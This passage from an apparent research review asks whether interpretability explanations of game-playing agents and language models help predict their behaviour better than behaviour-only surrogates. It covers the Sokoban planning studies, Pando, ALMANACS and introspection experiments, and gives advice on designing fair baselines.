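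| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random edits also sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in most conditions, though the rate varied greatly from one random list to another. The probe weights still did much better, especially in the third layer. Bush and colleagues had fitted the probes to ordinary games, not edited ones, so the probes couldn't have memorised which edits would work.

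Edits could also make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it there blocked the way to a second box. The agent failed all of these levels if it moved at once, but solved most of them if Bush and colleagues first made it stand still for a few steps, which gave the network time to extend its plan. Adding one direction to one square could have the same effect as the extra time. In the second layer, editing the agent's path this way worked well, but editing the box's route worked no better than a random edit.

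### Reading the algorithm from the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to read another DRC agent's plan without probes. This agent also has 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A channel is the set of values that one of these numbers takes across the board, so the agent has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and found 59 that trace future routes. One channel, for example, is strongly active on squares from which a box will later move down.

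To check these labels, they erased what the route channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The route group is larger, so they also erased a random 37 of its channels. The share still fell by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

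Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the channels, using 10,000 recorded moves. Edits to the channels for box routes succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits that used a probe. For the agent's own routes, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it. This is close to overwriting the logits, so we learn little about planning from that figure.

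Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the weights between channels once they knew what the channels meant. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

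If negative activations erase blocked routes, as they do on this account, making those activations positive should preserve the routes. The researchers tested this in 512 levels, at moments when a route was fading next to a negative activation. The route survived in 85.1% of cases in channels for long-term plans and in 48.9% in channels for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activations in the short-term channels, such as choosing between competing routes.

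The account still doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving its starting position by one square sometimes changes its plan. A surrogate trained on enough games might predict these choices better than the known mechanism does.

### Could a copy have predicted the effects?

A surrogate can't show an investigator which activations to edit, because its internals needn't correspond to the original's. But it might predict what the agent would do after a successful edit. If we already knew that an edit made the agent treat the short path as closed, we could put a wall across that path and run the surrogate. A good surrogate would take the long way, as the edited agent would. It would lack only the link between this behaviour and particular activations in the network.

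In a further test, Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence in the agent's weights that it takes whichever of two routes its computation completes first. Ordinary play conceals this rule because shorter routes normally need fewer steps of computation, so the agent usually takes the shorter one. A surrogate fitted to its moves would therefore learn to prefer short routes, a different rule that usually leads to the same moves, as following the key and following the door did.

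To tell the rules apart, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's activations at the start of a level. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one still stopped two squares short, the agent took the shorter route. They tried this on only one level, and the agent may never reach such a starting point in a real game. The result is therefore evidence about the mechanism, but it may not improve predictions of ordinary moves.

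Taufeeque and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to repair the agent. They had trained it on 10 × 10 boards, and it could solve a zigzag level on boards of up to 15 × 15. An investigator could find this limit by testing larger boards. The activations that represent a route fade as the route gets longer, which probably explains the limit. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25. An investigator with only records of the original agent's moves couldn't have worked out this change or predicted its effect.

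The repair has limits. The agent's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so a small probe had to choose the moves on larger ones. On ordinary boards, this probe agreed with the original layers only 77.9% of the time. Stronger multipliers are also unreliable. The paper's main text reports that a factor of 1.4 solved a 40 × 40 level, but its appendix says that 1.2 solved levels of that size and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

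An investigator might be able to learn some of this without the original agent's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar route channels in four other DRC agents trained from different random starting weights, and most of these agents also had the connections that let a stronger route suppress a weaker one. An investigator who knew the original's architecture could train their own DRC agent, study it, and correctly guess that the original extends its routes from both ends. To edit the original, they would still need to know which of its channels did what.

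### Do explanations help people understand agents?

A test of an explanation needs a group that sees only the behaviour, whether the subjects are people or networks. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) included two such groups in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They showed people summaries of Pacman agents at play. Some summaries contained states that the agent was likely to visit, and others contained states that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked out as important, based on the agent's Q-values for the available actions. Each kind was shown with and without saliency maps, so two of the four conditions showed behaviour alone.

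The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output for one action and divides that number among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. The method requires access to the network's weights and activations, so comparing summaries with and without the maps tests whether information from inside the network helps.

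Participants judged which of two agents performed better and described an agent's strategy. Those who saw the important states did significantly better on both tasks than those who saw the likely ones. In most cases, adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although there was some evidence that they helped people identify what information an agent relied on. Huber and colleagues also review two earlier studies in which people predicted a game-playing agent's next action, and neither found a clear advantage for saliency maps. The maps themselves may be part of the problem, along with people's difficulty using them, because Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps can suggest explanations that fail when tested.

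The better summaries, like the others, used recordings of the agent playing. Choosing the clips required Q-values, but those are the network's outputs, so an investigator who can see them doesn't need the weights. Better-chosen examples helped these participants more than a view of the network's internals did.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive, while the fourth lost points for every moment it survived. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions with each type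 of explanation, which gave about 400 answers per type.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
| A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for the agent's next action | 22.5% |

The most successful explanation was a recording of behaviour. The reward forecast came second, mainly because it revealed one of the goals. Only the forecast for the agent whose goal was to lose a life included negative rewards, and participants who saw it identified the goal 50.5% of the time. For the other goals, they did little better than chance. The sentence about the next action also seemed to work for one goal, staying alive, which participants identified 46.5% of the time. Much of that success may reflect a preference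 for the answer, though, because participants who saw these sentences chose "staying alive" in 36% of all their answers.

The video showed a series of moves, while the sentence and the saliency map concerned only one, which gave the video an advantage unrelated to the quality of the explanation. To test whether a saliency map contributes anything, Towers and colleagues would have had to add it to the video for some participants, as Huber and colleagues did with their summaries. Towers and colleagues also had no group without an explanation and no group that saw a surrogate, such as a short decision tree.

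Towers and colleagues treat the training reward as the agent's goal. But if one of the Ms. Pacman agents had learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, the researchers could have marked an accurate answer wrong.

Participants' confidence and ratings were a poor guide to how well an explanation worked. With the video, more confident answers were more often correct, but with the sentence about the next action they were less often correct. Participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to use and how well they understood it did not correlate with accuracy. Researchers who collected only ratings could therefore favour an explanation that teaches people nothing.

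### Which baselines are missing?

These experiments answer different questions, and each leaves out a comparison that would show whether the explanation adds something to the behaviour data.

| Study | What the design can establish | Missing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Whether internals improve a predictor trained on the same recorded moves | For MuZero and Thinker, simulation with the same agent; for DRC and IMPALA, activations from another agent |
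| Bush and colleagues | Whether the agent represents routes and acts on them | A surrogate that sees the whole board and predicts the same routes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Which channels and weights produce the plan | A surrogate's predictions of the agent's ordinary moves |
| Huber and colleagues | Whether saliency maps help people who can already see the behaviour | A readable surrogate |
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four explanations best reveals the training reward | No explanation, a readable surrogate, and the video combined with each other explanation |

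The gap is widest in the studies with people. Zhang and colleagues gave participants explanations based on a decision-tree surrogate, and Huber and colleagues showed saliency maps computed from an agent's internals, but neither study included both. Comparing their results wouldn't help much, because the studies used different games and tasks.

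## What do tests on language models show?

A language model is a policy whose actions are the tokens it produces. Researchers can fine-tune one to follow a known rule, then use a second language model to predict its answers. Both steps are easy to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers can run the comparison that most of the game studies left out, in which two predictors get the same behaviour data but only one also gets information from inside the policy.

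### Hiding a rule in 720 models

Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* around that comparison. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, each to answer yes or no according to its own randomly drawn decision tree. The models decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated a policy. Every input had ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The shallowest trees tested one field, with a rule such as "yes if the car is used". The deepest trees tested four fields along every path and contained 15 tests in total. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that agreed with their tree on more than 95% of held-out examples.

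A third of the models learned to give only the answer, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false one.

For each model, the researchers drew 100 inputs at random. They gave GPT-5.1 the model's answers to ten of them, together with one tool's output for the same inputs, and GPT-5.1 wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to the other 90 inputs. An examples-only agent followed the same steps without a tool. Another agent without a tool was shown how the model continued the words "yes, because" or "no, because".

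The gradient tool scores a field by how strongly the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits responds to it:

$$\text{score}(\text{field})=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{field}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at the network's input. Relevance patching (RelP) gives similar scores but changes some steps of the backward calculation. It uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the Pacman saliency maps. The other tools included the logit lens, sparse-autoencoder features with automatically written descriptions, and circuit tracing, which produces a graph of the features that influenced the answer.

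The table gives the percentage of held-out answers that each agent predicted correctly. The figure in brackets is the field F1, which compares the fields named in GPT-5.1's rule with the fields the model uses.

| Added to the ten examples | Models that give no reason | Models that give the true reason | Models that give a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 (78.4) | 79.4 (75.7) | 78.7 (75.6) |
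| Plain gradients | 77.9 (73.6) | 75.8 (71.4) | 77.6 (73.7) |
| Logit lens | 74.6 (62.1) | 72.8 (60.4) | 75.5 (65.1) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 (63.2) | 72.0 (58.2) | 74.9 (64.7) |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 (60.2) | 70.7 (57.0) | 75.5 (65.6) |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 (65.7) | 81.8 (80.5) | 73.1 (56.2) |
| Nothing | 75.0 (61.6) | 73.0 (60.1) | 75.0 (64.2) |

Asking a model for its reason works better than any tool if the reason it gives is true, but slightly worse than using the examples alone if the reason is false. Relevance patching beats the examples-only agent by 4 to 6 points in all three conditions, and plain gradients beat that agent by about 3 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all use the model's internals but show no reliable benefit.

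Relevance patching helps more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. On models that give no reason, it raises field F1 by 16.8 points and accuracy by 4.7. A reader who knows which fields matter must still work out where each numerical threshold lies and how the tests combine, and ten examples are often too few to determine this. With trees of depth four, field F1 rises by 22.7 points, but accuracy rises only from 57.2% to 60.8%. With trees of depth one, the examples-only agent already reaches 94.4%, so accuracy has little room to improve.

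With three queries instead of ten, relevance patching leads the examples-only agent by about 10 points, both on models that give no reason and on models that give a false reason. The lead shrinks as the number of queries grows, but the ranking of the methods stays much the same up to 50 queries.

### Why did most of the tools fail?

Zhong and colleagues looked for the cause in the scores that each tool assigns to the fields. For 80 car-buying models and the five fields with two values, they measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was being scored, what value it had, and whether it belonged to the model's rule, which is the only one of the three that shows how the model decides.

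| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

One of the models answered yes for every used car. For a used white BMW, relevance patching scored the car's condition highest and its colour lowest. The sparse autoencoder produced features described, for example, as references to the BMW brand. Such features are active whenever the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the answer. Some descriptions mentioned the car's condition, but GPT-5.1 had no way to tell that the answer depended on it.

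The test favours some tools over others. For the sparse autoencoders, a field's score depends on features whose descriptions mention that field, so a feature that meant "this car qualifies" would contribute nothing, however closely it tracked the decision. The low percentages therefore show that the descriptions were uninformative, but the activations may still have contained the rule. Gradients have an advantage because they measure how the answer responds to each field, which is close to what the reader has to predict.

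The researchers also gave Claude Code, an AI coding agent, about 25 hours to improve on these methods. It tried 78 variants, including ones based on attention weights and hidden activations, but found no useful new source of information inside the models. Its best version scored 82.7% on car-buying models, against 80.7% for relevance patching, and 80.6% against 79.2% in the other two scenarios. One change that helped was searching the ten examples for thresholds that fitted the answers. Gradients were used to choose which fields to search, but the thresholds came from the behaviour data.

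### A surrogate that knows the rule is a tree

Part of the gain over the examples-only agent could arise because GPT-5.1 doesn't make full use of the ten examples. A stronger baseline is the program that starts with 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and takes a vote among them.

| Method | No reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching with GPT-5.1 | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
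| Vote among trees | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |
| Examples only with GPT-5.1 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |

Averaged over the three conditions, the vote closes about three-fifths of the gap between the examples-only agent and relevance patching, without using the model's internals. On models that give false reasons, it nearly matches relevance patching.

In every condition, the 90% confidence interval for relevance patching overlaps the one for the vote, but this doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. Much of the spread comes from some trees being harder than others, which affects both methods alike. Zhong and colleagues tested both methods on the same models, so an interval for the difference on each model would probably be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. On these figures, relevance patching probably leads by about two points.

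The vote uses information that a real investigator wouldn't have, namely that every rule is a tree with at most four levels and that the ten named fields are the only inputs. Surrogates without this information do much worse. For example, on models that give no reason, predicting each answer from the most similar example reaches 65.1%. The vote's score is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary surrogate would do on a deployed model.

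But the comparison also puts relevance patching at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.1 doesn't know that the rules are trees. If the voting program received the relevance scores as well as the examples, the predictions with and without the scores would rest on the same assumption, and any remaining gain would be better evidence of privileged information. The vote isn't an ideal predictor either, since 50,000 random trees at each depth cover only a small part of the possible four-level rules. It is also weaker at identifying fields, with an F1 of 68.0 against 78.4 on models that give no reason. These two scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the program names fields by counting how often they appear in the surviving trees.

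No agent in *Pando* can choose its queries, and this limit probably matters more than the reader's ability. Suppose an investigator has records of two cars, one that the model would buy and one that it wouldn't. They can copy half of the second car's field values into the first car's record and see whether the model's answer changes. If they keep halving the set of fields that could explain the change, they need at most four queries to find a field that affects the answer. They can narrow down a threshold in the same way with a few more queries.

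Zhong and colleagues used black-box queries to establish which fields each model uses, changing each field 10,000 times and recording how often the output changed. Anyone with enough queries could therefore learn from the outputs what relevance patching recovers. Claude Code proposed changing the field values during the automated search, but the researchers ruled this out because the benchmark forbids new inputs. Relevance patching is therefore useful to an investigator with a handful of fixed records, but *Pando* doesn't show that it would help one who can experiment freely. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as a natural next step.

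### Predicting without an explanation

An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), gave less encouraging results, even for gradients. It tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as power-seeking and sycophancy. It excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because on such questions an explanation could have improved GPT-4's predictions merely by teaching it the subject.

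Each question was a scenario with five gaps filled in, and each gap had 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, so GPT-4 couldn't simply interpolate between recorded answers. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar recorded questions and the model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In most conditions it also received an explanation of each recorded answer, but never one for the test question, because that might have revealed the answer.

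The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With a similar question that got a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| With the model's own step-by-step reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the words that received most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
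| With the words ranked highest by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Logistic regression on the recorded answers | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average recorded answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |

None of the explanations reliably improved on the examples. A logistic regression, a very simple surrogate, came within 0.01 of GPT-4 on both models. The clearest success was on sycophancy, where showing Flan-Alpaca's answer to a contrasting question reduced the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15. But that explanation consists entirely of recorded behaviour, so it adds no privileged information.

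GPT-4 might have been unable to use any explanation, so Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial policy whose logit was a weighted sum of five features. With only examples, the divergence was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always predicting the average. A vague description of which features mattered reduced it to 0.30, and the actual weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple policy. Explanations also did not clearly help ten people who made predictions for a sample of the questions overall, though some explanations helped them on questions about hiring.

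The results may differ from those in *Pando* because the models had learned different things. Each of Zhong and colleagues' models follows a rule based on a few named fields, so a list of the important fields describes much of the policy. The *ALMANACS* models had no planted rule, and Mills and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which a linear surrogate did badly. They also reduced the gradient results to a list of 25 words, which discarded the size of each effect.

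### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Recent tests focus on the explanations language models give for their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. It then predicts again with the model's explanation of its original answer. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that this difference can be small simply because the predictor was already accurate, and negative if the explanation misleads.

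The results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's self-explanations do help predictors anticipate its answer to a changed question, and help more than explanations written by other models. The comparison is a useful control because another model can explain the subject of the question equally well but has no access to the first model's computation. The benefit declines as the changed question moves further from the original, much as a local surrogate becomes less reliable away from the state it was fitted to.

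*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. It gave them to five predictors, ranging from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit from the models' ordinary explanations. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves made their explanations more specific, but the specific claims were often wrong. Weak predictors did better with the trained explanations, while strong ones did worse, so a test with only a weak predictor would have made the training look successful. The paper suggests that its results may differ from another study's positive results because the two studies used different kinds of task.

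If a model's explanation of its own behaviour is better than explanations from other equally capable models, the model may be using information the others lack. Other researchers have tested this directly by training models to predict their own behaviour.

### Can a model predict itself better than an observer can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second, the surrogate, to predict the first model's behaviour. Both learned from the same number and kind of examples, so if the first model predicts itself better, it may have information about itself that the examples don't contain.

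The questions were hypothetical. A model might have to predict the second character of its answer if asked to continue a list of animals, or say whether it would choose the option that made more money. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues trained the models on six sets of tasks and tested them on six others.

| Model to predict | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
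|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being generally more capable. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

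Another experiment tested whether the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but they gave it no new training in self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

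Binder and colleagues propose that the model uses self-simulation, in which it works out internally what it would answer and then reports a property of that answer. If this is right, the trained model has an advantage over the surrogate because it can run the policy on the new question, which the surrogate can't do. An investigator with black-box access could do the same with one query, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would be easier on these tasks.

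The advantage of self-prediction disappeared in cases where a single query isn't enough, which is where it would be more valuable. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

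### Self-knowledge or similarity?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in architecture and training data, so each may be hard for the other to imitate for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing nearly identical models. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

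They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with one grammatical and the other not, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match a near-identical model's.

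A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but being the same model gave no further benefit. Only pairs of unrelated models did significantly worse than a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

This identifies a control missing from Binder and colleagues' earlier experiment. If a version of Llama with different starting weights had learned to predict the original as well as the original predicted itself, the original's advantage over GPT-4o would have come from similarity between the predictor and its target. The finding doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training.

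*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reading consistent with both results. On this reading, models predict themselves better than others do because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but this doesn't show that models are aware of their own processing. This suggests that a surrogate built from a close relative of the policy could have much of the same advantage.

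Another dispute is whether a model introspects when it correctly infers its own sampling temperature from its recent text. Comşa and Shanahan argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that it does, in a minimal sense. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that an outsider could draw the same conclusion from the same text. They reserve the term "introspection" for a process more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

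In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and judged their own temperature. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those told to write a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Their judgements were no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither beat guessing. The study is a good demonstration of using other models as a control, but a weak test of self-knowledge in general, because temperature is applied to the logits after the network has finished its calculation, so the network may contain no record of it.

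The closest test to an ordinary audit comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), in which models predicted how they would behave in a range of evaluations. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured results when they were given only an abstract description of the behaviour, and 0.19 when they were also given a record of their own past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28 (95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.19). Claude may be a better analyst than some of the models it was compared with, and 0.28 is still a modest correlation. Even so, any self-knowledge these models had improved predictions less than better analysis of the behaviour data did.

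### Training a model to explain its own activations

A model can use self-knowledge for more than predicting an output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can learn to describe its internal activations more accurately than another model can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, includes this "privileged access hypothesis" among the field's core hypotheses.

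Li, Guo and colleagues took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature already had a description, such as "city names". They inserted a feature into an explainer model's input and trained the explainer to produce the description. Explainers of a different size or family from the target also needed a learned linear map to convert the target's activations into their own format.

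The table shows two results on a scale with a maximum of 100. The first is how well the explainers described features they hadn't seen in training, which a language model judged by comparing their descriptions with the existing ones. The second is how well their descriptions of whole activations, which were absent from training, predicted where similar activations would occur.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
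|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained its own activations far better than Qwen did, and better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is almost nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did just as well. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved greatly once a trained linear map aligned the two models' activations. These results fit the findings of Song, Mahowald and Hu: the advantage comes mostly from representing information in a similar way, as related models do.

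The advantage is still useful in practice. When the target explained itself, it needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method that copies the description of the most similar feature. An investigator training an explainer should therefore probably start from the policy's own weights or those of a closely related model.

Li, Guo and colleagues report the same pattern when explainers predict how the target's answer will change if someone replaces one of its activations or deletes part of its input, such as a hint. An investigator can find out the effect of deleting a hint with one more black-box query. Replacing an activation requires white-box access, but anyone who has the activations and weights that the explainer relies on can run that experiment too. On these two tasks, a trained explainer can save computation, but an investigator could get the same information by running the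 target model.

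## How should a fair comparison be designed?

In a fair comparison, two predictors receive the same evidence about a policy, and only one also receives the explanation. The predictor without the explanation must be as good as the evidence allows, or the comparison will overstate how much the explanation adds. Both conditions are easy to break by accident, so the investigator should make the decisions below in order and record them before looking at any test results.

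### State the claim

An investigator might claim that an explanation helps people predict a policy's actions, identifies what causes them, or shows how to change them. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, so what to measure depends on the claim.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input with its explanation and predicts the output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader predicts the output for a changed input, as in the tests of language models' explanations of themselves. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation of the original action doesn't normally contain the answer for the changed input.

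To test a claim about causes, the investigator changes the feature identified as the cause in the explanation and checks whether the action changes. They should also change features that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. Their results are compared with those of someone who can make the same number of changes but has no explanation to help them choose where to start. To test a claim about interventions, the investigator edits the network and checks whether the edit has the predicted effect. They compare it with random edits of the same size and with edits found by trial and error with the same effort.

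Researchers should also specify which policies and states their claim covers and how large a gain would matter. "The explanation improves understanding" is too vague to be proven false, so a testable claim would be "In states from new episodes, the explanation raises accuracy by at least three points over the best surrogate."

### Fix the access and the query budget

The budget sets how many times the investigator may query the policy, who chooses the states, and whether each query returns an action or a full set of action probabilities. All policy outputs that the explainer's developers used count towards the budget, including those used to choose the explainer's settings.

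If an explainer learned from activations in 50,000 states, the surrogate should get the policy's outputs in those same states, even if the explainer never used those outputs. Someone had to run the policy to read the activations, and the same run could have produced the outputs.

For the same reason, an explainer that predicts the next action should work only from states other than the test state, as the tools tested by Zhong and colleagues do. Reading the current activations is reasonable if the explainer must predict something that a single run doesn't reveal, such as the move five steps later. The surrogate should then get the policy's current output and any simulator the investigator has.

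The next step is to build the best surrogate the budget allows. This usually means trying several kinds of model and keeping the one that predicts best in validation episodes separate from the test episodes. If the budget includes new queries, the surrogate's developer should choose them, for example in states where several candidate surrogates disagree. The explainer and the surrogate should also get the same number of tuning attempts, a rule that researchers easily break when they have spent much longer on the explainer. A surrogate that can't fit its training data needs more work before it can serve as a baseline.

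### Measure what the explanation adds

A fair comparison needs three scores, for the surrogate alone, the explanation alone and the two together, because an explanation's own score doesn't show what it adds to the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate predicts 80% of a policy's moves, a reader with only explanation A predicts 78%, and a reader with only explanation B predicts 60%. If the reader also gets the surrogate's predictions, and accuracy is then 80% with A and 86% with B, only B supplies something the surrogate lacks, even though it scores lower alone.

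Reporting only the gain can mislead if the policy changes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains language models so that their behaviour and their explanations agree. Training the behaviour raised the accuracy of predictions made without any explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%, while training only the explanations left it almost unchanged at 73.2%. A higher baseline leaves less for an explanation to add, so the measured gain can fall even when the explanations are no worse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a normalised gain, intended to stay informative as models become more capable. Normalising helps with comparisons between models, but readers still need the scores with and without the explanation to see which one changed.

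### Choose the baselines

Each baseline removes one innocent reason for a good score.

| Baseline | What it receives | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only predictor | The state and the rules of the task, but nothing about this policy | The explanation only conveys how to do the task |
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded states and the actions the policy chose | The gain comes from patterns that this surrogate can find in the actions |
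| Policy distillation | The same states with the policy's probabilities or logits | The gain comes from the alternatives the policy nearly chose |
| Logits | The policy's scores in the current state, when the task is to predict something later | The explanation only restates the policy's preferences and how strong they are |
| Local surrogate | Outputs from an equal number of queries near the state | A few nearby queries would have been as useful |
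| Explainer without activations | The explainer's training, the state and the question | The answer comes from the explainer's own knowledge or training |

The explanation has to outperform the best of the surrogate models tested, but this shows only that it is better than the surrogates the investigator built. A larger cloned network might still capture a pattern that a smaller one missed.

The task-only predictor can be surprisingly accurate. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always predicting the correct label would score 50%. A language model given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The same texts may have been hard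 for both models, or some of the "correct" labels may have been wrong.

Explanations then had little left to add, and their quality hardly mattered. In a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The language model's average score was 71.2% with either. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make more use of explanations. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent of the emotions dataset is a policy with habits that a good player wouldn't expect.

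### Match everything else

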